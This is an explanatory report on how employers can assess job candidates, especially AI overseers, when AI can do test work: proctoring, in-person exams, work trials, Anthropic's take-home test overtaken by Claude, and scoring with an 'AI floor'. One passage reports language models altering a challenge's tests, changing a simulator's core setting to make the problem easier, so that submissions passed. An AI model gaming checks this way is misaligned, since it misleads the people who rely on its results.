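In a more recent experiment, Scherrer and colleagues tested whether webcam monitoring affected scores on an online intelligence test. The test covered reasoning, short-term memory, processing speed and divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas). Of the 226 participants, 77 refused a webcam. The researchers monitored 74 of those who agreed and left the other 75 unmonitored. Monitoring made no significant difference to scores overall. The monitored group scored higher on divergent thinking than the people who refused a webcam, but people who refuse may differ in other ways, such as motivation. Participants received a fixed payment,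 so they had little reason to cheat. Even so, about 4% of the monitored group visibly cheated, mostly by taking notes or photographing the screen.

The researchers concluded that proctoring is essential for memory tasks but less important for complex reasoning. That seems a poor guide for hiring now that models can do the reasoning. A webcam catches clumsy cheating but can miss a phone beside the monitor, a small earpiece, or a helper who can see the screen. At a test site, the employer can collect phones and provide the computers. The remaining risks, such as leaked questions and impostors, existed before AI.

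### Examination bodies return to test centers

Two large examination bodies have decided that remote supervision is no longer secure enough. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global professional body, moved its exams into test centers in March 2026. Its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* makes an exception for countries without a center. ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said that online safeguards could not keep pace with cheating methods, particularly those using AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*. ACCA also said AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point", according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026).

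The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, followed with in-person testing in August 2026. AI was one reason, and ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to another, services in mainland China that had helped people cheat on the remote test. LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) reports that when candidates could choose where to test, remote test takers were 40% of the total but accounted for most of the "score holds", in which LSAC delays a result, often to investigate. If they accounted for just over half, a remote test taker was about 1.5 times as likely to have a score held as someone at a center. A hold doesn't prove cheating, but each one takes staff time and leaves the candidate waiting.

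These decisions are stronger evidence about remote proctoring than the lack of a score gap in 2022, because both bodies had years of experience with remote exams and their students valued the convenience. A small employer is a less attractive target for organized cheating, since it tests few people and can write new questions each time. These advantages help against leaked answers but don't stop a candidate from using a chatbot.

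### Live interviews and oral defenses

A live interview shows the employer how a candidate reasons as well as what they conclude. The government interview in the Campion study had three questions on experience and motivation, seven on hypothetical situations and six on past behavior. Two trained assessors scored every answer against written descriptions of good and bad responses. The interview took two hours of assessors' time per candidate, plus preparation and scoring. That is only slightly more time than the one-to-one proctoring took, but one assessor was an expert from the job, whose time is harder to spare.

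Employers that hire for AI safety often use the interview to test honesty and willingness to disagree. *High-impact roles hire differently. Here’s what you need to know*, a guide for applicants from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, lists questions that a staff member has asked or been asked in interviews. One is "What do you think we're doing wrong?" Another asks for a belief that most of the candidate's friends don't share, and the interviewer promises to argue against the answer. These are good questions for a future auditor, who will have to defend unwelcome findings, provided the interviewer scores the quality of the reasoning. An interviewer who scores by impression may favor people who argue well.

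Anthropic uses a similar approach. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, its candidates go through up to five rounds of interviews and tests, including a "culture interview" on their values and on ethical dilemmas. The company expects them to think critically about Anthropic itself.

Candidates can still use AI to prepare, by having a model predict likely questions and draft stories about past behavior for them to memorize. In a remote interview, they may also read answers from the screen, though pauses and eye movements could give them away. Recorded interviews, in which the candidate answers set questions with no interviewer present, offer much less protection than live ones, where the interviewer can ask a follow-up that the candidate did not rehearse. Campion and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT considerably raised scores on recorded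 interviews.

In an oral defense, candidates answer questions without AI about work they have already submitted. Someone applying to be an evaluator might submit a plan for testing whether a model hides failed tests from its users. The interviewer then asks why the plan uses 300 runs, which result would change the conclusion, and what the candidate would cut if the budget were halved. A candidate who copied the plan from an AI can prepare for the obvious questions by asking the AI to explain it. The interviewer can check understanding better by changing one of the plan's assumptions, because the candidate then has to work out the consequences on the spot.

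An oral defense takes longer than an ordinary interview because the interviewer must first read the work and choose questions about it. It is also harder to standardize because those questions differ for each submission, and structured interviews predict performance much better than unstructured ones. Employers can recover some of the structure by asking everyone the same kinds of question, such as one about a rejected alternative and one about a changed assumption, and by scoring the answers on a common scale. No one seems to have estimated the validity of oral defenses in hiring, so their advantage over a good structured interview is plausible but unproven.

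### Work trials

A work trial can show, for example, whether a candidate asks for missing information or changes course after criticism, which an hour of questioning cannot. METR, a research organization that studies what AI systems can do autonomously and how well they can evade monitoring, usually chooses from five steps: a code screen, take-home work tests, technical interviews, behavioral interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. METR's *Careers* page says it pays for tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions, and reimburses travel and lodging. The trial is the most expensive step and comes last, after the cheaper ones have narrowed the field.

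Trials elsewhere last from a week to several months. In Employee Benefit News' *Hiring managers use work trials as AI resumes make interviews harder*, Jennifer Dulski, who runs the software company Rising Team, says that a week is usually too short to judge both the quality of someone's work and their values. She recommends trials only for people who have passed rigorous vetting, because several employees must spend time briefing and supporting each candidate. Rising Team pays candidates a full-time salary during the trial.

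Paying five finalists full salary for a week costs about 10% of one annual salary. If colleagues on similar salaries spend as much time supporting them, the total is about 19%. Dulski cites an estimate that replacing an employee costs between 50% and 200% of their annual salary. If the figure is 100%, the week-long trial pays for itself if it lowers the risk of a bad hire by 19 percentage points. A two-day trial costs about 8%, so it has to lower the risk by only 8 points. These figures exclude any harm a poor overseer does before leaving, which would justify spending more.

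AI is harder to exclude from a trial than from an exam. Even in a two-day office trial, the candidate can consult a model overnight. In a trial lasting weeks, a ban would also be artificial if the team uses AI every day. But a trial still protects the employer because it involves so much unscripted contact. Colleagues can ask about a decision minutes after the candidate makes it, and a candidate who understands nothing of their own output will struggle to discuss it for two days.

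Secrecy limits how realistic a trial can be. Dulski advises keeping candidates away from sensitive documents and strategies. At an AI developer, that would presumably include unreleased models and unpatched weaknesses in safeguards, which make up much of an overseer's work. Employers can instead use an old case whose outcome they know, which also makes scoring easier.

### Anthropic's rules for applicants

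Anthropic at first asked applicants not to use AI at all. Fortune (2025) reported the ban in February, and it was still in force in May. *Anthropic issues ironic warning to job applicants* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that applicants had to answer the question "Why Anthropic?" in 200 to 400 words, and that the company said it wanted to assess their interest and their "non-AI-assisted communication skills".

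By July, the company had relaxed the rule. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks applicants to write the first draft of their résumé and answers themselves, then lets them use Claude to refine the text. They may also use it to research the company and practice for interviews, but they still may not use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic says otherwise. Burleigh (2025), in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, suggests that the earlier ban was hard to police and that fairness may also have contributed to the change, since Anthropic uses Claude to write job descriptions and develop interview questions.

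The new policy lets candidates use AI to polish their work but still bans it where the company wants to see their own thinking. The company can enforce the ban in a live interview, but in a take-home test it has to rely on the candidate's honesty, as with any unsupervised test.

According to 80,000 Hours, practices vary more among the organizations whose jobs it advertises, many of them in AI safety. Nearly all use work tests, which can take many hours and are usually paid. The tests often contain more work than a candidate can finish, so that employers can see how they set priorities. Employers also want candidates to explain their reasoning and flag what they are unsure about. Some tests permit AI, but 80,000 Hours warns against submitting a barely edited AI response, because the employer could have produced that itself. Many of these organizations are small and have no dedicated hiring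 staff, which may explain why they rely on take-home tests that nobody has to supervise. But current models can also set priorities, explain their reasoning and flag uncertainties, so these features no longer show that a person did the work.

### Essays, portfolios and track records

Employers could instead rely on what a candidate has already written or done. Before its supervised stage, the government employer in the Campion study had two experts score detailed accounts of each applicant's accomplishments. But AI can now write such accounts too, and an experiment in Ghana shows the effect of many applicants using it.

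For *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (2025), Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott worked with a nonprofit that recruits graduates to teach in poor rural schools. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, they ran 697 applications, each with six essays, through a detector of AI-written text. About 60% of applicants had submitted at least one AI-written essay, and 31.6% had submitted entirely AI-written applications. The detector had flagged none of the previous year's essays, so false alarms probably don't account for much of this. AI-written essays were longer and contained fewer specific details, and human graders gave them higher marks. The graders became more skeptical as they read more applications, which halved the gap in marks.

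Applicants with high enough marks could attend a full day of in-person assessment, with a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a mock lesson and an interview. The assessors had not graded the essays. Where humans alone had decided whom to invite, 20% of applicants with entirely AI-written applications received an offer, compared with 21% of the others. The smaller group had only about 61 people, so the true difference could be considerable. Still, the results don't support rejecting people because a detector flags their essays.

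The essays also kept some value as evidence. GPT-4 graded every application using the nonprofit's criteria, and where its marks decided who advanced, 39% of applicants received an offer, compared with 21% under human grading. Part of the reason is that GPT-4 marked more generously and so let more people through, but its highest-ranked applicants also did better than those the humans ranked highest. When two people graded the same answer, they agreed only 44% of the time. The nonprofit may therefore have lost more information to inconsistent marking than to AI writing. That may not hold today, since any AI-written essays came from early-2023 models, and more applicants probably use AI now.

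Published work and past projects are harder to produce overnight than an essay, but they also may not be the candidate's own work. An oral defense can help here too. A candidate might bring an audit report or a model evaluation and explain why they trusted a particular piece of evidence or what they would do differently now.

Relying on past work favors people with long careers, because work done before capable AI models existed is better evidence of what its author can do alone. Younger candidates have little or no such work, and AI oversight depends heavily on recruiting people with little past work to show. Much of the best work is also confidential or was done by a team.

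References can fill some of these gaps, because a former colleague saw how the work was done. 80,000 Hours says that most of the organizations it works with share promising candidates, including people they narrowly rejected. Such a referral lets another employer use what the first learned from its tests and interviews, with almost no extra effort. Referrals don't help capable people whom nobody in the network has met.

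### Objections

The examination bodies saw no drop in applicants, which is the first worry about supervised tests. LSAT registrations for August 2026 were about 5% higher than a year earlier, close to the 6% growth over the previous testing year. Entries for ACCA's June exams rose from 111,639 in 2025 (opentuition_team, 2025, *ACCA pass rates*, a student forum post) to 119,662 in 2026 (ACCA, 2026). The ACCA comparison is weak because few students had been testing remotely. Only 2,550 of 35,150 on-demand exams were remote (FE News, 2025, *Pass rates announced for June 2025 ACCA exam sitting*).

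Job applicants also have less reason to travel than students do. In the latest cycle, about 80,000 law school applicants submitted 573,000 applications, so each could use one LSAT score for about seven applications on average, while someone applying to seven AI safety organizations might face seven separate tests. In Ghana, the nonprofit invited 494 applicants to the in-person day and only 247 came, partly because it held assessments on fixed dates, often at short notice.

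Losing half of the invited candidates can substantially lower the performance of those hired. An employer that picks 10 people from 80 using a method with a validity of .42 can expect them to perform 0.69 standard deviations above the average of those invited. If only 40 turn up, and they are no better or worse than the rest, the figure falls to 0.53. Keeping all 80 but using a method with a validity of .32 would give the same result. Offering several dates and paying for travel would probably cost less than developing a better test. Employers could also share one supervised test, as law schools do.

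Traveling to a test center is much harder for some people than for others. LSAC found that 93% of domestic test takers lived within an hour of a center. It still allows remote testing for those more than three hours away and for people whose accommodations, such as a human reader, would disturb others. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports complaints that ACCA had one center in Northern Ireland and none in Devon and Cornwall, and one student described a 280-mile round trip. Work trials exclude the many people who cannot take a week away from their current job. Shorter or part-time trials can reduce this problem, but they show less about the candidate.

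Supervision may also make people nervous. Steger and colleagues suggested that lower anxiety at home might explain part of the score advantage in unsupervised tests. But monitoring did not significantly lower scores in the webcam experiment, and the government candidates rated remote and on-site assessments as equally fair. Averages can hide a few people who do badly when watched, and their results are weak evidence of how well they would review code alone. Letting candidates practice the format should help, and 80,000 Hours has published two of its old work tests for this purpose. Dulski argues that work trials suit introverts better than interviews, where they have to answer on the spot.

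A more serious limitation is that an employer sees little of each candidate's behavior. Suppose one candidate reaches a sound conclusion on 80% of difficult cases and another on 60%. In a trial with five such cases, the weaker candidate will do better 14% of the time and tie 21% of the time, so the employer has about a one-in-three chance of not seeing which is stronger. With 20 cases, that chance falls to about 11%. These figures assume that the cases are independent and that the employer can tell a sound conclusion from an unsound one. An employer with two days for a trial may therefore learn more from many short exercises than from one large project, although a project is better for observing persistence and teamwork.

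Some critics would object that work without AI no longer resembles the job. Anthropic says in its guidance that its staff use Claude every day, yet it bans Claude from most interviews. A test can predict job performance without resembling the job, as ability tests do. But the validity studies behind these methods compared unaided scores with performance in jobs that people mostly did without AI. If an overseer now spends the day directing models and checking their output, a memo written alone in 45 minutes may predict performance less well than it once did. Nobody will know until employers compare such scores with the later work of the people they hire. Until then, employers can design the supervised exercise around decisions they expect the overseer to make personally, such as whether the evidence in a test report is strong enough to delay a model's release.

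## Setting problems that current models fail

An employer that can't bring every candidate to a test site could keep its take-home test and fill it with problems that current models can't solve. It then doesn't have to watch the candidates or forbid AI, because anyone who copies a model's answer gets a poor score. Such a test also fits employers' needs, since they have less need to hire a person for work that a model already does well.

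The argument holds only if current models fail the problem, the people who solve it have the skill the employer wants, and this skill carries over to the job. The best-documented attempt to meet all three conditions comes from Anthropic, whose own models kept beating its test.

### Anthropic's test for performance engineers

Performance engineers make AI models run faster on accelerators, the specialized chips for training and running them. In November 2023, Anthropic was buying accelerators faster than it could hire people to program them. Tristan Hume, a lead on the performance team, asked for applicants on Twitter and got more promising ones than Anthropic could evaluate with its usual interviews, so he spent two weeks designing a take-home test. He recounts the test's history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, which Anthropic published in January 2026.

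Candidates received an accelerator simulated in Python and a program that ran very slowly on it. They had to make the program finish in as few clock cycles as possible, and in the original version they first had to find a bug. The simulated chip could carry out several instructions in the same cycle, apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and split work between cores, but the starting program did one thing at a time. Candidates had to work out which steps could run at the same time, and a viewer showed them what every part of the chip was doing in each cycle.

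Hume wanted the problem to resemble the job without requiring narrow expertise. The program moved data through a branching tree and did not involve neural networks, because most performance engineers had not yet worked on them. He avoided problems that depend on a single insight, because luck affects the results too much, and made this one deep enough that even strong candidates would not finish. Candidates worked unobserved in their own editor for four hours. He thought this was closer to real work than a 50-minute interview, which leaves little time to understand an unfamiliar system or build tools for debugging it.

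Anthropic allowed AI in this test from the start, as an exception to its usual rule for take-home tests. Hume expected AI to have trouble completing a long problem alone, so candidates could use the tools they would have on the job and still have to show their own skill. About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its current performance team.

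### How Claude overtook the candidates

Claude had already solved one of Hume's interview questions, a live one he wrote in 2023 that relied more on problem solving than on knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic still uses the question because its other live questions are no harder for Claude.

The take-home test stayed useful for longer. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which wrote a faster program than almost any human had in four hours. Few candidates other than the very best still stood out.

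He repaired the test by finding the point at which Opus 4 began to struggle and making that the new starting point, so candidates began with a program already about eight times faster than the original. He also cut the time to two hours, mainly because candidates had trouble finding four free hours, which was delaying hiring by weeks.

The second version worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 passed the hiring threshold in under an hour. The model then stopped because it had concluded that the speed of the chip's memory prevented any further gain. Most people reach the same conclusion, but there is a way around the limit, and the model found it when Hume told it what cycle count was possible. After two hours it had matched the best score any human had achieved in that time, which was set by someone who relied heavily on Claude 4.

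| Program | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Original slow program | 147,734 |
| Starting point of the two-hour version | 18,532 |
| Claude Opus 4, after many hours | 2,164 |
| Best human in two hours | about 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in a casual session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours with extra computing power | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours with extra computing power | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved setup | 1,363 |
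| Claude Opus 4.8, one three-hour run | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5, one four-hour run | 999 |

The first figure comes from documentation of the code on Mintlify, the last two come from Paradigm, and the rest come from Anthropic. Paradigm, an investment firm, published its figures in *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the guide to its public leaderboard. It warns that each of its results comes from a single run and that others may not reproduce it.

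Anthropic retired the test and released it in January 2026 as an open challenge with no time limit, inviting anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code and a résumé. People still had an advantage when given unlimited time. In its notes on the public version (2026), Anthropic says the best human result was well below 1,363 cycles but doesn't give the number, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5 has beaten it. The 1,487-cycle threshold no longer separates people from models, since Opus 4.8 got below it in three hours with no human help.

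On the first day of the challenge, every entry below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. In one typical case, a model noticed that using several cores brought no speedup, found that the simulator was set to one core, treated this as a bug, and changed the setting. The people who submitted these programs either had not checked how the model got its result or hoped that Anthropic would not check.

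### A realistic replacement and a strange one

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He resisted, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people were still doing vital work alongside Claude, and he thought a test should be able to detect their contribution. Others suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude does alone. But people typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude is so far ahead that a candidate might do best just by watching it work.

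Hume first tried another realistic problem, based on one of the hardest optimizations he had done at Anthropic. It involved rearranging a grid of data on a chip without making several operations compete for the same section of memory. Opus 4.5 found a shortcut he had not thought of: rearranging the whole calculation instead of the data. When he changed the problem to block the shortcut, the model got stuck at first but solved it once he gave it more time to think.

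He concluded that he had picked the wrong kind of problem. He had worked out his solution from first principles, but engineers on many platforms had struggled with the same difficulty, and Claude had learned from what they wrote. This makes it hard to design realistic tests that models fail, because a task is representative of a job when many people have done something like it, and a model has usually learned from their work.

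For his next test, Hume gave up on realism and borrowed from a series of puzzle games in which players write programs for severely limited machines. In one game, each chip holds about ten instructions and stores only one or two numbers, so a player may have to store information in the program's current position. The test has several puzzles of this kind, and candidates try to solve each with as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first one he wrote. He added more and had colleagues confirm that people with less experience of such puzzles than he had could still beat the model.

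The test comes with no debugging tools, so candidates have to decide whether it is worth the time to add a few print statements or ask a model to build an interactive debugger. That decision still tests a little practical judgment. The test may also depend less on luck than the original, because the puzzles are independent and a bad start on one has less effect on the rest. Hume writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have," though he regrets losing it.

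### How long a novel problem lasts

Hume's first version lasted about 15 months and his second only several months. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) still described the puzzles as the current version in late October, and Anthropic does not seem to have announced a newer one. Hume reported testing the puzzles only against Opus 4.5. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, and nobody has published how they do on the puzzles.

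ARC-AGI-3, a public test of AI reasoning, provides a better record of how quickly novelty can wear off. It consists of small games that resemble no existing game, use no words or numbers, and come with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game at the test's launch in March, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The designers kept a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, so a typical person might well fail some of the games. The scoring also penalizes inefficiency severely, so a model that needs ten times as many moves as a capable human gets 1% for that level.

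The gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The model used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapted setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes results in which it scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

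The higher figure matters more to an employer, because a candidate can use whichever setup works best. The adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit in its context window. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Hume's grid problem likewise seemed safe until he let Claude think for longer. An employer who pastes a problem into a chatbot once and gets a wrong answer has learned very little about what a determined candidate could do. Anthropic could also test its own models before release, whereas most employers will find out that a new model beats their test after candidates do.

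The cost of running a model offers only weak protection. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, which might deter some applicants. But *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available model that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The system ran for nine hours on a single high-end graphics card with no internet connection, so cutting off a candidate's internet access at home would not stop someone with that equipment.

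*ARC-AGI-3* also explains how models come to master tasks that were designed to be new. A developer asks a model to invent more tasks of the same type and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeated millions of times, this covers so much of the range of possible tasks that a newly designed one is no longer very new to the model. The foundation believes this happened to its earlier tests, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the tests' color code correctly in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code or mentioned the test.

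The training method works only where a computer can check the answers. Employers want the same property in a take-home test because it makes scoring cheap and fair. Hume's puzzles have this property, since a program either works or doesn't and anyone can count its instructions. Making a novel test easier to score therefore also makes it easier for a developer to train a model on similar tasks.

An employer's private puzzles might last longer than the ARC tests, which offered large prizes and publicity, because developers have little reason to target a hiring test that few people have heard of. But Claude solved Hume's grid problem even though it was secret and newly written. The questions also won't stay secret if 1,000 candidates see them.

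Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes a new take-home challenge that Opus 4.5 solved almost at the first attempt. The company, which makes AI research software, now thinks that setting the difficulty just beyond what models can do leads to constant rework. TechSpot reports that Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, dropped coding interviews for his team in October 2026 and has not settled on a replacement.

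### Whether the people who solve it do the job well

A problem that models fail is useful for hiring only if the people who solve it are the ones the employer wants. Puzzle scores could also reflect practice with similar games, or skill at steering a model through the parts it can do. Steering is part of the job for an engineer who will work with Claude all day, so scores that partly reflect it are less of a problem.

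Hume's evidence that his tests select good engineers is encouraging but thin. The top scorer among the first applicants soon found a way around a fault that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best performers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and Anthropic hired them with confidence because of their scores. For the puzzle version, Hume writes that scores "correlate well with the caliber of candidates' past work", and that one of his most capable colleagues outscored every candidate so far. He gives no correlation figure for either version and does not compare these people with those who scored badly. Anthropic hired few low scorers, so it could not easily know how they would have performed.

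A test that lasts only months may become obsolete before anyone can gather better evidence that it predicts job performance. Suppose an employer hires 40 people with one version, waits a year, and compares their scores with their performance. If it finds a correlation of .33, the average that Sackett and colleagues estimated for work samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .02 to .58. The test could be nearly useless or better than any method in their table, and by the time the employer learned this, a newer model would probably have beaten it. Pooling results from successive versions would help if they all measured the same thing, but that is doubtful when one simulates a chip and the next is a set of puzzles.

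Giving up realism might reduce predictive accuracy less than Hume fears. In the same estimates, general ability tests did almost as well as work samples, even though they look nothing like any job. The later, lower figure for ability tests would make the loss larger. If unusual puzzles mainly measure general reasoning, they should predict performance about as well as an ability test does. That would be respectable for a cheap first stage, though the puzzles would be far from the close match to the job that Hume originally wanted.

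The test for performance engineers is at least visibly linked to their work. Candidates make a program smaller or faster, engineers make programs faster on the job, and a machine can measure success in both. But that link is weakening. Hume reports that his team now spends more of its time on hard debugging, system design, checking that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. He finds these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. Overseers use several of them too.

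### A policy problem with no answer key

The link is weakest for policy work and for much of evaluation, as trying to write a suitable problem shows. Suppose an invented country requires its three AI developers to report serious incidents. Last month the largest reported 40 and the other two reported none. The regulator can afford either surprise inspections at the two silent companies or a confidential hotline for staff at all three. The candidate reads two pages of invented facts, which no model can have been trained on, and writes a one-page recommendation.

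But no one can say what the right recommendation is. One candidate might favor inspections because silence is suspicious. Another might prefer the hotline because it covers all three companies and would keep working after the inspectors left. A third might recommend spending nothing until the law defines "serious". Experts would disagree too, because the choice depends on how the companies would react and on how much the regulator is willing to damage its relations with them to catch one that is hiding something. Time might settle part of the argument if the country were real. Inventing the country keeps the answer out of a model's training data, but it also means there will never be an outcome to score recommendations against.

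The employer could ask ten experts and use the majority view as the answer key. If they split six to four, four of the experts would be marked wrong, and a model trained on what experts write has a good chance of guessing the majority view. Scoring the quality of the argument is fairer to unusual answers, but current models also write well-argued memos. The employer could use a real past case with a known outcome, but the model may know the outcome too, and a sound decision can turn out badly through bad luck.

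Another repair is to add facts that give part of the task a right answer. Suppose the largest developer has 40 million users and the other two have one million each. At the same rate of incidents per user, each small company would average one incident a month and have none in about 37% of months. Both would have none in about one month in seven. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of concealment, and a candidate who treats it as proof has made a mistake. This part of the task is easy to score, but a current model would get it right because it is now a statistics question.

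If a task has no agreed answer, the employer cannot establish that models fail it. The employer can show that a model's memo differs from what its staff would have written, but the model might be right.

Evaluators fall somewhere in between. An evaluator who is good at factual questions, such as whether a test scenario contains a bug, may be poor at judging whether five bad runs in 300 are enough to delay a release. Elicit looks for prioritization, taste and communication, which it expects to remain useful for screening for longer as models improve. These skills are closer to an overseer's work than puzzles are, but they need human judges, who will disagree about taste as they do about policy.

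Novel problems could still be useful in a supervised test, where it doesn't matter whether models can solve them. An employer hiring evaluators might give candidates 30 minutes to work out the rules of an unfamiliar system from as few experiments as possible, as the ARC-AGI-3 games require. Candidates could not have memorized the answer, and the employer would not have to rewrite the exercise whenever a new model came out. The exercise would be a reasonable test of how someone investigates such a system, but not of what they would recommend afterwards.

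## Allowing AI and measuring what the person adds

Some employers now let candidates use AI in tests, as they will in the job, and try to score what each person contributes, instead of trying to keep AI out or design tests it can't yet pass. This suits hiring overseers, who will work with AI for much of the day. But the score reflects the combined work of the person and the model, and a capable model can achieve most of that score alone.

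### Employers that expect candidates to use AI

Canva, a design software company, told engineering candidates in 2025 that it expected them to use AI in technical interviews. Almost half of its frontend and backend engineers already used an AI coding tool every day, but its interviews still had candidates write algorithms by hand. When Canva tried its old questions on AI tools, the tools answered them correctly in seconds. Newton describes the new interviews in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*. Interviewers who might once have asked for a simple simulation of cells on a grid now ask for a system to manage takeoffs and landings at a busy airport. They look at how candidates break down a vague request, which parts they hand to the AI, and whether they find and fix faults in its code.

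Other companies have followed. Google planned to let some candidates use its Gemini model from the second half of 2026, in an interview where they analyze existing code. *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2026) reports that interviewers would score prompting, debugging and "output validation", meaning whether the candidate checks what the AI produces. Meta's further reason for a similar pilot was that allowing AI makes cheating with it less effective, according to TechRadar's *Meta says it will let candidates use AI in some job interviews*. Anthropic, by contrast, still bars AI from assessments unless the company has explicitly permitted it.

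*Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026), an academic paper, similarly argues that if the job involves AI, employers can let candidates use it and assess how they split up a problem, verify the result, and explain and modify what they submit. However, the paper cites a survey of 32 people involved in recruiting software engineers, most of whom reported that their organizations had not changed their methods in response to AI coding tools.

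There is little evidence so far that these interviews pick better people. Newton reports "strong predictive signals about candidate performance" but gives no figures. Canva also found that candidates with little AI experience often struggled, and concluded that they lacked the judgment to guide the tools. But some may have just been new to the tools, and an employer that rejects them loses able people who might have met the standard after a few weeks of practice.

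An interviewer who watches a candidate work can at least see which ideas came from the candidate and which from the AI. It is much harder for an employer with a thousand applicants to design a test whose score reflects what each person added without anyone watching every step.

### What books and calculators changed

Examiners have allowed tools before, and each time they had to rewrite the questions. Books supply facts, so an open-book exam has to ask candidates to apply facts instead of looking them up. The SAT, the American college entrance test, began to allow calculators in 1994, and researchers found that the effect of calculators on a test of mathematical reasoning varied from question to question. The national assessment of American schoolchildren now sorts its mathematics questions by how much a calculator matters in answering them.

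In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) trace this history and explain why AI doesn't fit it. Someone using a calculator still has to decide what to compute, but an AI assistant can often do the whole task correctly.

In 2015, the international PISA tests measured teamwork by pairing students with computer characters that followed a script, so that every student met the same partner. Scripting an AI assistant would defeat the purpose, because it would remove the mistakes that a person working with AI has to handle. Peh and colleagues instead give every candidate the same fixed version of a real model. Before using a question, they measure how often that model passes it with no skilled help.

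### The AI floor

They call this pass rate the AI floor. More exactly, it is the chance of passing a question with the best low-effort use of AI that involves none of the skill being tested. Such uses include pasting in the question and submitting the AI's answer, pasting the question in pieces, and relaying every new message to the AI.

The floor enters the mathematics of testing through a simple assumption. A candidate who can do the human part of a task passes. One who can't falls back on the AI and passes with probability c, the floor. Let F be the probability that a given candidate can do the human part. The probability of passing, P, adds the two routes together:

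P = F + (1 − F) × c = c + (1 − c) × F

F depends on the candidate's skill, written θ (theta), and on two properties of the question:

F = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, meaning the skill at which a candidate has an even chance of doing the human part, and a measures how steeply that chance rises with skill. Psychologists have long used the same formula for multiple-choice tests, with c as the chance of a lucky guess. The number of options limits that chance, but when candidates fall back on an AI, c can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the AI always solves the question, c is 1 and everyone passes.

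A floor also makes the question less informative about everyone who takes it. Statisticians measure how much a question reveals by its information, which is the square of the slope of P (how fast the chance of passing rises with skill) divided by P(1 − P). More information means a smaller margin of error in the estimate of a candidate's skill. For a candidate whose skill equals the question's difficulty, F is one half and its slope is a/4. Without a floor, the information is therefore (a/4)² ÷ ¼, or a²/4. With a floor, P is (1 + c)/2, 1 − P is (1 − c)/2, and the slope shrinks to (1 − c)a/4. The information becomes

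(a²/4) × (1 − c)/(1 + c)

so the question keeps a fraction (1 − c)/(1 + c) of what it would otherwise reveal. At a floor of 0.5 this is one third, and the employer needs three questions to do the work of one.

The next table shows this effect for several floors. The last column shows what share of the candidates who pass a single question can do the human part, assuming that 30 in 100 of all candidates can.

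| AI floor | Information kept | Questions needed to replace one with no floor | Share of passers who have the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 1.1 | 90% |
| 0.10 | 82% | 1.2 | 81% |
| 0.20 | 67% | 1.5 | 68% |
| 0.30 | 54% | 1.9 | 59% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 3 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 19 | 32% |

The loss is worse for weaker candidates. With a floor of 0.5, someone with a 10% chance of doing the human part passes 55% of the time, and someone with no skill passes 50% of the time. The question keeps only 9% of its information about the candidate with a 10% chance, compared with 47% for one with a 90% chance. A test with a moderate floor is therefore better at picking out the strongest candidates than at separating weak candidates from middling ones.

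Real candidates don't fit the assumption exactly, because they edit parts of the AI's answer and sometimes fail tasks they could have done. But the formula shows why an employer should measure how well the AI does alone before interpreting a candidate's score.

### Measuring the floor before candidates see the question

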